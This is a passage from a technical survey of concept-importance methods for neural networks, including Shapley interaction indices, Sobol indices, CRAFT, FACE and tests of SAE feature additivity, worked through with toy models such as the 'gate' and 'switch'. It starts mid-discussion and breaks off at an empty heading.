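ACE ranks its concepts by their TCAV scores, so the first row indirectly compares CONE-SHAP with TCAV, and CONE-SHAP does much better. Most of the gain, though, comes from removing segments instead of measuring slopes. Removing one segment at a time, without sharing credit, achieves 72% of the improvement in the second column and 67% in the third. The test also favours methods based on removal, because it measures importance by removing segments. Li and colleagues did not compare CONE-SHAP with ConceptSHAP or with TCAV on human-chosen concepts. They say that both rely on human labels, although ConceptSHAP can discover its concepts without any.

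CONE-SHAP's per-image scores vary sensibly. In one picture of a jeep, the front window was the most important concept, with a score of 0.49. In another, where the window wasn't visible, the body ranked first. But CONE-SHAP can't separate concepts that occupy the same pixels. Removing a striped segment of a zebra also removes part of its horse-shaped body, so the method could not evaluate the gate model's subset "body shape without stripes".

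### Measuring the interaction itself

The simplest way to measure an interaction is to subtract the separate effects from the joint effect. This gives the double difference

Δ = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

The double difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the gate and the switch. If each concept adds 0.5 independently, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, and if either concept alone is enough, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. It therefore distinguishes the three models that had the same Shapley values. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which a positive value means synergy and a negative value means redundancy.

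With more than two concepts, the double difference can depend on which other concepts are already present. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all these contexts:

φᵢⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

Suppose an analyst of the gate model adds a third concept, "zebra-patterned", which can fully replace "striped". The logit is 1 if the body is horse-shaped and at least one of the two pattern concepts is present. For "striped" and "horse-shaped", the double difference is 1 when "zebra-patterned" is absent and 0 when it is present, because the stripes are then unnecessary. The index is the average of these two values, 0.5.

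One drawback is that the shares and the interactions together no longer add up to the total. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, compare this index with two others that do. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each concept only its effect when it is alone and assigns everything else to the pairs. Faith-Shap treats the problem as a regression. It looks for one number per concept and one per pair so that, for every subset, the numbers of the concepts and pairs inside it add up as closely as possible to the value of the subset. The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set, and very small and very large subsets get more weight than those in the middle. The formulas in that paper give these results for the example with two pattern concepts:

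| Concept or pair | Shapley value and interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Zebra-patterned | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Horse-shaped | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Striped and horse-shaped | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Zebra-patterned and horse-shaped | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Striped and zebra-patterned | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| Total | 3/2 | 1 | 1 |

All three indices find synergy between each pattern and the body shape, and redundancy between the two patterns. But they disagree on an example from Tsai and colleagues, a team of 11 people in which each person adds 1 to the team's output, each pair subtracts 0.1 because some people don't get along, and a person working alone produces nothing. Faith-Shap gives each pair an interaction of −0.091, close to the 0.1 that each pair subtracts. The Shapley interaction index gives 0 and the Shapley-Taylor index gives +0.1.

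The indices disagree because they weight the contexts differently. The double difference for two people is 1.9 when no one else is present, −1.1 when one other person is, and −0.1 when two or more others are. The Shapley interaction index gives equal weight to each of the ten possible team sizes, and the double differences average 0. The Shapley-Taylor index gives more weight to small teams. Tsai and colleagues chose the example to show the advantage of their own index, but the lesson applies to all three. The sign of an interaction can depend on which index is used, so it's worth looking at the double differences themselves.

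The average can also hide an interaction, just as the TCAV score can hide an effect. Suppose a model computes h = abc from three concepts, each +1 if present and −1 if absent. The double difference for a and b is 4 when c is present and −4 when it is absent, so the index, which averages them, is 0. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, use a t-test to find pairs whose average interaction differs from zero, and group the features that interact. Their test would not detect any pair in this model, and they acknowledge that it can miss such pairs. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) splits the index by the number of other variables present, which would reveal the 4 and the −4.

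### Estimating the indices

Computing the indices exactly requires the value of every subset, and 20 concepts have about a million subsets. The simplest way to approximate Faith-Shap is to run its regression on a random sample of subsets. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that works for all indices of this family. It rewrites the index of a pair as a weighted sum of the values of all subsets, where each weight depends only on the subset's size and how many members of the pair it contains. A single evaluation of the model can therefore update the estimates for all pairs at once.

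SHAP-IQ's estimates are unbiased, and the probability that one is off by more than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where K is the number of sampled subsets and σ² is the variance of one weighted sample. In tests on a language model, SHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than the existing sampling methods for the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices. For Faith-Shap, the regression was better on the language model, while SHAP-IQ was better on an artificial problem with 30 features. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case.

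Both papers contain real examples that resemble the switch. For one film review, SHAP-IQ found a highly positive interaction between "not" and "bad". Tsai and colleagues found an interaction of 0.818 between "never" and "forgot" in a review that praised a film, even though each word counted as negative by itself.

### The second derivative along two CAVs

None of these indices uses TCAV's slopes, but one can measure an interaction with slopes too. If a second concept b changes the effect of a, the sensitivity to a, S_a(z) = ∇h(z) · v_a, should change as the activation z moves along b's own CAV, v_b. The rate of that change is the mixed second derivative

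M(z) = lim (ε→0) [S_a(z + εv_b) − S_a(z)] / ε = v_aᵀ H(z) v_b

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the logit. It doesn't matter which concept comes first. An analyst doesn't need to compute the whole matrix, because the difference between two sensitivities, one at z + εv_b and one at z − εv_b, divided by 2ε, is a good approximation.

In the switch, the sensitivity to a is b, which grows at a rate of 1 along its own CAV. The mixed derivative M is therefore 1 at every input, so its values don't cancel as the sensitivities do.

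Using the same CAV twice gives the curvature along a single concept. For the peak, this is −2 at every input, so the curvature doesn't cancel either. Negative curvature together with sensitivities of both signs is a good reason to draw the response curve. Negative curvature alone doesn't prove that the effect reverses, because a logit that rises ever more slowly also has negative curvature.

Imprecise CAVs can easily distort second derivatives. Suppose the layer in the peak example also stores a concept b that doesn't affect the logit, and the CAV for b leans 30 degrees towards a. The mixed derivative is then −2 × sin 30° = −1 at every input, even though a and b don't interact, because it includes part of a's curvature. An analyst who finds a nonzero mixed derivative should check that the two CAVs are not too similar and that neither concept has a large curvature of its own.

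### Networks made of flat pieces

A more serious obstacle is that many real networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph consists of two straight lines. A network of ReLUs is also made of flat pieces, and *SmoothHess* (2023) notes that its Hessian is therefore zero almost everywhere. The gate is a single ReLU whose mixed derivative is 0 at all four inputs, so an analyst who relied on that derivative would conclude that stripes and body shape don't interact.

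Larger steps solve this problem. The finite version of the mixed derivative is the double difference along the two CAVs:

D = h(z + αv_a + βv_b) − h(z + αv_a) − h(z + βv_b) + h(z)

Computing D requires four runs of the later layers per input, and no gradients. If we start from the zebra at (1, 1) and remove the same amount of both concepts, D is 0 for amounts up to 0.25, because all four points lie on the same flat piece. It then rises to 1 at an amount of 0.5 and stays there. As with a single step, the analyst should try several step lengths and check that the activations remain realistic, including those with both concepts changed.

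Another option is to smooth the network. In *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which introduced Integrated Hessians, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee replace each ReLU in a trained network with SoftPlus, a curve that approaches the ReLU as its parameter β grows. The mixed derivative then depends heavily on β. For the gate at (1, 1), it is 0.79 with β = 1 but 0.002 with β = 10. A small β also changes the model noticeably. At β = 1, the zebra's logit rises from 1 to 1.31. Integrated Hessians adds up second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input, instead of measuring only at the input, so it can pick up a bend anywhere on the path. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of points needed along the path, and this bound grows with β².

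Like reversals, double differences disappear when only a linear step follows the layer, so the analyst should measure them earlier in the network. They also depend on whether the analyst uses logits or probabilities. With two classes and a logit of 2a + 2b, the concepts don't interact in the logit, but the probabilities are 0.50 with neither concept, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. The double difference in probabilities is −0.28, which looks like redundancy.

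### Which methods have been tried on concepts

ConceptSHAP and CONE-SHAP were tested mostly on concepts that an algorithm had discovered. *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) also uses concepts as players, and removes a whole concept from a time series instead of individual measurements. All three methods give each concept a share of the credit but don't measure interactions between concepts.

Researchers tested the interaction indices on input features. Tsai and colleagues used words and table columns, and Fumagalli and colleagues used words, image segments and artificial features. Integrated Hessians and SmoothHess also concern input features, as does *H-Sets* (2026), which uses the Hessian to find groups of interacting features in images. None of these works tests a mixed derivative along two CAVs. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the players need not be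 raw inputs and that researchers have already computed Shapley values for neurons. The mathematics therefore also applies to concepts, but there is little evidence about how reliable the results are when the concept directions are imprecise.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) is probably the closest test. It examines how well the effects of single sparse autoencoder features in language models predict the effect of a combination. Adding pairwise interactions to the prediction improved the ranking of new combinations in all 18 settings. In steering experiments on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, agreement between the predicted and real rankings rose from 0.59 to 0.78, and the ordering error fell from 0.144 to 0.061. This is good evidence that interactions between directions inside a network are common and large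 enough to matter. However, the features come from an algorithm, and many don't correspond to a concept a person would have chosen.

### What counts as absent

Every method in this family except the mixed derivative needs a definition of "absent", and the answer can change completely with it. In the switch model, zero is a convenient baseline, but no phrase has a = 0 or b = 0. One could instead compare "good" with another phrase. The results for h = ab at (1, 1) are:

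| Baseline | Share of a | Share of b | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "bad" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "not good" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "not bad" | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Average over all four phrases | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is correct for a different comparison. "Good" and "bad" differ only in a, so a gets all the credit and no interaction appears. "Good" and "not bad" have the same logit, so there is no difference to share, although changing only one of the concepts would reverse the verdict. The last row includes "good" itself as a baseline, which contributes zeros. This row agrees with the first because of this particular model, and averaging over real inputs is often safer than using a single artificial baseline. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) lists both versions and a third that draws its baselines from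 counterfactual inputs.

A bad baseline can cause errors. *LCE* (2024) computes Shapley values for concepts in ultrasound images of tumours, and finds that the model classifies a completely black image as benign with 96% probability. Removing concepts by painting them black therefore gives the model strong evidence that the tumour is benign.

The absent concepts can also be filled in according to the present ones, but then a concept the network doesn't use can get credit. Suppose half of all pictures show stripes, grass appears in exactly the same pictures, and the logit h = a depends only on stripes. The average logit is 0.5 over all pictures and 1 over pictures with grass. If v(S) is the average logit over pictures that share the concepts in S, grass and stripes each get 0.25. If the analyst instead sets the present concepts directly and lets the others vary as they do in the data, grass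 gets 0 and stripes get 0.5. Xu and colleagues call these the observational and the interventional value function. The interventional function is better for finding out what the network uses, but it requires evaluating striped animals without grass, which the network may never have seen.

### Which concepts take part

The shares also depend on the list of concepts. In the gate model with only "striped" and "horse-shaped", each gets 0.5. Adding the synonym "zebra-patterned" raises "horse-shaped" to 0.67 and leaves the two pattern concepts with 0.17 each, or 0.33 together, even though the network is the same. Yeh and colleagues delete one of any two concept directions whose dot product exceeds 0.95, which reduced their list for the animal photographs from 70 to 53. Concepts that overlap less can still split their credit. Treating each pair with a strongly negative interaction as a single player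 helps avoid this.

Leaving a concept out has opposite effects in different methods. Suppose the analyst of the switch model doesn't think of negation and includes only a. If v is the logit, b stays at its actual value, so setting a to zero lowers the logit from 1 to 0 for both "good" and "not bad", and a gets full credit, 1. With ConceptSHAP, a alone can't predict the sign of the logit, so a gets 0. The completeness of the list is then also 0, so the analyst can at least tell that something is missing.

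## Measuring importance as a share of output variance

Positive and negative effects can cancel in an average but not in a variance, because a variance averages squares. Sensitivity analysis, the study of which inputs to a model matter, uses this fact. The analyst varies all the inputs at random and measures how much of the output's variance comes from each one. These shares are called Sobol indices, and the inputs can be concepts.

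### Two indices for each concept

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the amounts of n concepts, drawn at random and independently of each other, and let Y be the logit. The first-order index of concept i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Averaging the output over all the other concepts gives one average for each value of concept i. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of the output, so it measures the effect that concept i has alone.

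The total index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the concepts except i. Here one fixes the others, lets concept i vary, and measures how much the output moves. The average over all settings of the other concepts, again divided by Var(Y), measures everything the concept is involved in.

In the gate model, if stripes and a horse-shaped body are each present half the time, the logit is 1 in one case out of four, so its mean is 1/4 and its variance is 3/16. The average logit is 1/2 with stripes and 0 without. The variance of these two averages is 1/16, and dividing it by 3/16 gives a first-order index of 1/3 for stripes. The total index uses the variance that stripes cause when the body shape is fixed. On a horse-shaped body, the logit is 1 with stripes and 0 without, so the variance is 1/4. On any other body, stripes have no effect, so the variance is 0. The average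 of these two variances is 1/8, and dividing it by 3/16 gives a total index of 2/3.

The difference between a concept's total index and its first-order index measures its interaction with other concepts. When the concepts vary independently, there is exactly one way to split the output into a constant, a part for each concept, a part for each pair, and so on, so that the parts are uncorrelated. Their variances add up to the variance of the output. For the gate, the constant is 1/4. The part for stripes is +1/4 when they are present and −1/4 when they are absent, and the part for body shape works the same way. The part for the pair is +1/4 if both are present or both absent, and −1/4 otherwise. Each of these three parts has a variance of 1/16, a third of the total. A concept's first-order index is the share of the variance that comes from its own part, while its total index also includes every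 other part that involves the concept.

| Model, all inputs | TCAV score for a | First-order index | Total index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate | 0.25 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The peak has only one concept, so that concept accounts for all the variance. In the switch, "good" and "bad" both have an average logit of 0 over phrases with and without "not", so the first-order index is 0. Reporting only first-order indices would therefore repeat TCAV's mistake with the switch. A total index of 0 is much stronger evidence that a concept is unimportant, because it means that changing the concept did not change the output for any combination in the sample.

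Total indices also detect the three-way interaction h = abc, for which the average pairwise interaction was 0. All of the variance comes from the three-way term, so each concept has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. But the gap between the two indices doesn't show which concepts interact, and total indices can add up to more than 1 because the variance from each interaction counts in full for every concept in it. Shapley values would instead divide that variance among the concepts.

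### What the squares remove

A Sobol index has no sign, so stripes would have the same indices if they lowered the zebra logit instead of raising it. The index also doesn't show on which inputs the concept helps. A model with the logit h = 2a has the same two indices as the peak, both equal to 1, although its logit never falls as a grows.

Some of this information is easy to recover by plotting the averages E[Y | Xᵢ], which the first-order index uses, against Xᵢ. For the peak, the plot would show the average output rising and then falling. For the switch, the plot is a flat line at 0, so the analyst has to split the inputs by the other concept to see the effect's direction.

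An index can also be high even if the concept hardly affects the output, because it measures only a share of the variance. If the logit varies by only 0.001 over all combinations, one concept may still account for most of that variation, so it makes sense to report Var(Y) along with the indices.

Finally, the shares depend on how often each concept occurs. If 90% of the animals shown to the gate model have horse-shaped bodies, and half have stripes as before, the indices of stripes rise to 0.82 and 0.91, and those of body shape fall to 0.09 and 0.18. The model hasn't changed, but its output now varies mostly with stripes because few of the animals lack a horse-shaped body.

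### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, applied total Sobol indices to concepts inside image classifiers. Their method discovers the concepts itself, so nobody has to collect example pictures. For one class, it works as follows:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class, whether or not the label is correct, and cut them into crops.
2. Run the crops through the network up to a chosen layer, and store the activations as the rows of a matrix A. The activations must not be negative, which is true of any layer that ends in a ReLU.
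3. Factorise A into two smaller matrices without negative entries, A ≈ UWᵀ, by minimising the squared error. Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. The experiments used 25 concepts.
4. For an image with concept amounts u, draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept (a mask) and multiply each amount by its mask.
5. Rebuild an activation from the reduced amounts, run the later layers on it, and record the output.
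6. Repeat with many masks and estimate the total index of each concept.

The factorisation lets concepts only add to an activation, which tends to produce concepts that people recognise. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", probably because people in ski pants often hold shovels in the training images.

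For the last step, Fel and colleagues use the Jansen estimator. For each mask, it redraws only the entry for concept i and runs the later layers again. If Y and Y′ are the outputs before and after this change, then

Tᵢ ≈ average of (Y − Y′)² / (2 Var(Y))

This works because half the average squared difference between two independent draws equals their variance, and here the two draws differ only in concept i. If the output of the later layers doesn't depend on the concept, every difference is zero and so is the estimate, even with few masks. With 32 masks and 25 concepts, the procedure runs the later layers 32 × (25 + 1) = 832 times per image and needs no gradients.

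The masks don't sample the same combinations as the table above, so they give different indices for the small models. For the phrase "good" in the switch, where a and b are both 1, the masked logit is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, so the indices of a are 0.43 and 0.57 instead of 0 and 1. The concept no longer looks neutral, but most of the interaction has disappeared, because a mask can weaken "good" but can't turn it into "bad". For the zebra in the gate model, the indices are 0.24 and 0.76. The plain horse has no index, because a mask can't add stripes, so its logit is 0 under every mask and the index would be 0/0.

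### How CRAFT's ranking compares with TCAV's

Fel and colleagues compared total Sobol indices with TCAV scores as ways to rank the same discovered concepts. They used a ResNet50V2, 100,000 random ImageNet images and five random seeds. In the deletion test, they removed concepts from the rebuilt activation, starting with the most important, and measured how fast the logit of the predicted class fell. In the insertion test, they started with no concepts and added them in the same order. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves in both tests, including when they found the concepts with three other factorisation methods. They published the results only as curves, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is.

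Both rankings use the same concepts, so the comparison isolates the importance score, unlike many comparisons of concept methods. But like the test of CONE-SHAP, it favours scores based on removal, because deletion sets concept amounts to zero and the masks move them towards zero.

The choice of layer could also explain part of the gap. If the activations came from the penultimate layer, each concept would have a TCAV score of 0 or 1, so a ranking of the 25 concepts would consist mostly of ties. Fel and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy gradients, and they expect the noise to increase further from the output. They did not compare total indices with first-order indices or with removing one concept at a time, so the test doesn't show that interactions contributed to the improvement.

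They also measured how well explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new images. A score of 1 means people predict no better with the explanations than without them.

| Task | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Families of leaves | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

ACE ranks its concepts by TCAV scores, so CRAFT's lead in the second column is encouraging. But the two methods also find concepts differently, and each condition had only 22 to 32 participants. On the foxes, people did slightly worse with either method than with no explanation.

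### When the rebuilt activation gives a different answer

CRAFT's indices describe a network that receives the reconstructed activations UWᵀ instead of the original activations A. If this substitution changes the network's predictions, the indices explain the wrong function, even if the estimates are accurate.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found that this happens. They took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", the network then got only 40% right. Their method, FACE, keeps CRAFT's factorisation and its Sobol scores, but changes the quantity that the factorisation minimises to

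½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q)

where p and q are the network's predicted probabilities for the original and the rebuilt activations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they move apart, and λ sets how much this matters.

With the added term, the network kept 100% accuracy on the rebuilt activations for all the classes shown. The concepts also did better in deletion and insertion tests. Bhusal and colleagues report the area above the deletion curve and the area under the insertion curve, so higher is better for both.

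| Network on ImageNet | Method | Deletion | Insertion | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | CRAFT | 0.752 | 0.932 | 0.240 |
| ResNet-34 | FACE | 0.891 | 0.969 | 0.220 |
| MobileNetV2 | CRAFT | 0.646 | 0.886 | 0.400 |
| MobileNetV2 | FACE | 0.882 | 0.974 | 0.221 |

Since both methods rank concepts by Sobol indices, these numbers are evidence for better concepts, not for the indices. The experiments also used the penultimate layer, where concepts can't interact in the logit, so a concept's total index for the logit equals its first-order index. Bhusal and colleagues say FACE could use earlier layers, though they tested it only on convolutional image networks.

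### Concept importance as ordinary attribution

Attribution methods usually score the pixels or words of an input. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) points out that concept scores are also attributions, with the concept amounts u as the input. The function being explained rebuilds the activation uVᵀ from the concept directions V and runs the later layers g on it. Any attribution method for this function, g(uVᵀ), then gives a concept score. The plain gradient with respect to uᵢ is TCAV's sensitivity, and the variance under random masks gives CRAFT's index. The paper derives seven more scores in this way.

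At the penultimate layer, these scores have simple formulas. The logit is uVᵀw + c, where w holds the output weights and c is a constant. Each concept contributes its amount times its slope, uᵢ(vᵢ · w), and the contributions just add up. Fel and colleagues prove that four methods give the best possible result there on deletion, on insertion, and on a third test that correlates importance scores with the effects of removing random sets of concepts. These are:

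- gradient times input, which multiplies each slope by the amount of the concept
- integrated gradients with a baseline of zero
- occlusion, which removes one concept at a time
- RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep the concept.

The four are optimal for the same reason, which is that all of them rank concepts by their contributions. (The paper prints half the contribution for integrated gradients, apparently a slip, but this doesn't affect the ranking.)

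Neither TCAV's slope nor the Sobol index is on the list. An invented zebra photograph shows why:

| Concept | Amount | Slope | Contribution to the logit | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Spotted | 1 | −3 | −3 | 0.69 |
| Mane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The slope ranks "mane" first, although the photograph shows no mane and removing the concept changes nothing. At this layer, the Sobol index is a concept's squared contribution divided by the sum of all squared contributions, so it ranks "spotted" first. Removing "spotted" raises the zebra logit by 3, but a ranking scores well on the deletion test when removing its top concepts lowers the logit. If no contribution is negative, squaring preserves the order, so the Sobol ranking is also optimal.

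The theorems are correct but narrow, because the tests measure importance by setting concepts to zero, and the four methods compute exactly that effect when the logit is a sum. Fel and colleagues also found that scores passed these tests more easily in later layers of a ResNet50, and they recommend using integrated gradients at the penultimate layer. That is reasonable advice for ranking what is present in an image, but the penultimate layer is the one layer where the analyst can't see an effect that reverses or depends on another concept.

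### What remains after additive and pairwise models

First-order scores would usually be enough if interactions inside real networks were tiny. Ma and colleagues measured the size of these interactions in language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and one token, kept or removed each with probability one half, and recorded the model's behaviour, such as the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one for subject–verb agreement. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives back the original activation and avoids the reconstruction error that FACE tries to reduce.

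They then fitted two models to the results. The additive model has a constant and one number per feature, which makes 17 coefficients. The pairwise model adds one for each of the 120 pairs. They call the share of the variance that a model leaves unexplained the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR). In terms of Sobol indices,

SAR₁ = 1 − (sum of all first-order indices)

and SAR₂ also subtracts the shares of all the pairs. For the gate, SAR₁ is 1/3 and SAR₂ is 0. For the switch over all four phrases, they are 1 and 0.

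The main experiments covered three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours, including copying a name, recalling facts and choosing a pronoun, with 1,000 prompts per behaviour for each model. For a typical prompt, the additive model left between 1.5% and 8.2% of the variance unexplained. Its rankings of new feature combinations were close to perfect, with an average rank correlation of 0.978, and adding feature pairs raised this to 0.996.

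These figures are for fairly late layers. The results for a task in which the model compares two numbers show how much the layer matters:

| Model | Layer | Left after additive model | Left after pairwise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 9 | 20.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 17 | 14.4% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 22 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 29 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 | 32.3% | 10.1% |
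| Llama-3.1 8B | 16 | 13.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21 | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 27 | 21.5% | 4.6% |

For three other behaviours, SAR₁ fell from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons, partly because fewer non-linear steps remain after a late layer. Smaller changes also look more additive. When Ma and colleagues halved the features instead of removing them, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine cases.

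The amount of interaction also depends on the choice of directions. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 features with random mixtures that spanned the same space and had the same sum. SAR₁ rose in all 18 combinations, sometimes only slightly, but from 2.2% to 12.0% for subject–verb agreement in Mistral. The low interaction is therefore partly due to using SAE features, and directions learned from a person's example pictures may interact more.

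Steering gave much larger residuals. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering features at different layers of Llama and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained and the pairwise model 39%. Some of this unexplained variance is probably fitting error. In five of the 14 subject areas, with 100 questions each, the pairwise model predicted new combinations worse than the additive one, which couldn't happen with unlimited data. Even in the main experiments, the estimate of SAR₂ changed by about 21% when the number of fitted combinations rose from 224 to 256. The finding that pairwise terms improve the fit is much more stable than the exact percentages.

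A low SAR₁ also doesn't rule out cancellation in a TCAV score, because Ma and colleagues compute SAR₁ within one prompt, whereas TCAV combines many inputs. Suppose "not" appears earlier in some prompts and isn't one of the 16 features. Removing "good" then has an additive effect within each prompt, so SAR₁ is 0, but the effect is negative in some prompts and positive in others. CRAFT also computes its indices per image, but they are based on squares, so they can't cancel when averaged over a class.

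*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) models interactions in the SAE's decoder. An ordinary SAE rebuilds an activation as a sum of features, such as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where z is how active a feature is and d is its direction. PolySAE adds higher-order terms, the simplest of which would be z₁z₂d₁₂, a direction that appears only when both features are active. That helps if the layer already stores the combination, for example a "zebra" direction in addition to "striped" and "horse-shaped". In the gate model, the layer stores a and b separately and only the later computation combines them. An ordinary decoder therefore describes that layer perfectly, and the interaction is visible only in the output, where Ma and colleagues measure it.

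Their design would also suit concepts that people choose. CRAFT needs enough concepts to rebuild the whole activation, and a short list such as "striped" and "horse-shaped" can't do that. An analyst could instead add random multiples of several CAVs to the original activation and estimate the indices from the resulting logits. None of the experiments with CRAFT, FACE or SAR tried this, so its reliability is unknown.

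### Concepts that don't vary independently

Random masks make the concepts independent by force, and the price is combinations that the network may never meet. Suppose that everything striped in the training pictures is horse-shaped and everything horse-shaped is striped, so that a and b are always equal. A network could then compute

h = a + 5(a − b)²

On every real picture the second term is 0, and the logit is 1 for a zebra and 0 for anything else. Masks that switch the two concepts on and off independently also produce stripes without the body, with a logit of 6, and the body without stripes, with a logit of 5. The first-order index is now 0.04 for stripes and 0 for body shape, and their interaction accounts for the other 96% of the variance. These figures are correct for the network, but nearly all the variance comes from including combinations that don't occur in real pictures.

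CRAFT's masks produce activations far from those of real images, even when the concepts are unrelated. They cut each concept to half its strength on average, and the probability that all 25 keep at least half is about 1 in 34 million. The indices therefore describe how the network responds to faint versions of an image. Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured how realistic rebuilt activations are, and the factorisation did fairly well, but they measured activations without masks. An analyst can check the masked ones with the Mahalanobis distance, or use milder masks, for example between 0.5 and 1, and see whether the ranking changes. Ma and colleagues similarly kept each feature with a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and pairs still improved the rankings in all nine combinations they tried.

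Another option is to draw the concepts as they occur together in real data. Both formulas can still be computed, but the parts of the decomposition are no longer uncorrelated, so the indices lose their usual meaning. Suppose h = a + b, where a and b are each −1 or +1 with a correlation of 0.8. The concepts don't interact, yet each has a first-order index of 0.9 and a total index of 0.1. The first-order indices add up to 1.8, and the total index minus the first-order index, which should measure interaction, is −0.8. The first-order indices are high because each concept also predicts the other, and the total indices are low because little variation remains once the other concept is fixed.

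As with Shapley values, correlation can also make a concept seem important when the network doesn't use it. If h = a and b has the same correlation with a, the first-order index of b is 0.64, although its total index is correctly 0.

The method of sampling subsets can cause the same problem. Ma and colleagues note that the weighting behind Shapley values favours very small and very large subsets, so the presence of one feature makes the presence of the others more likely. Differences between successive SAR values are then no longer shares of variance, so Ma and colleagues drew each feature independently.

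Grouping avoids both problems when a few concepts are strongly correlated. The analyst gives the group one mask, so its members vary together, and computes one index for the group. In the example with the term 5(a − b)², stripes and body shape then stay equal, the masks produce no impossible animals, and the group gets all of the variance. The analyst can find such groups by checking the correlations between the columns of U over real images. The group's index can't show which member the network responds to, because that requires inputs in which the members differ.

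## Testing a concept while holding other concepts fixed

When two concepts often occur together, the score for one can reflect the other. Nicolson and colleagues showed this for TCAV by training networks on three versions of Elements, their synthetic dataset of coloured shapes. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also have other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were.

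The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated in the first version, slightly similar in the second and almost identical in the third. For the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers in the first network. In the second network, "red" also had high scores.

A slight similarity between a concept's CAV and the direction of a relevant concept can be enough to give an irrelevant concept a high score, because TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose a layer has one entry each for triangle, stripes and red, and the logit is the sum of the first two. The gradient is then (1, 1, 0) at every input. If the CAV for "red" is (0.2, 0, 0.98), its sensitivity is 0.2 at every input, so "red" gets the highest possible score, 1, although the logit doesn't depend on red.

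Nicolson and colleagues conclude that their network probably doesn't use red, because it misclassified none of the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This suggests that the network doesn't need red, but red might still raise the logit, since it reliably indicates a triangle in this dataset. Recolouring a striped square and running the network again would test this more directly.

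They recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any scores. An analyst could also subtract the part of the "red" CAV that lies along the "triangle" CAV. In the example above, this leaves a sensitivity of 0 if the "triangle" CAV is exactly (1, 0, 0). The correction is less reliable if the "triangle" CAV is inaccurate. If it also points partly towards red, say (0.98, 0, 0.2), the corrected sensitivity is about −0.2, and the score drops from 1 to 0.

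The contrast pictures can also entangle concepts. In a test on skin photographs, CAVs for medical signs were only 50–65% accurate with random pictures as the contrast. Using pictures that lacked the sign raised accuracy to 60–75%, but opposites such as regular and irregular blood vessels then often had the most similar CAVs, probably because they shared contrast pictures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores.

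### Position in the image

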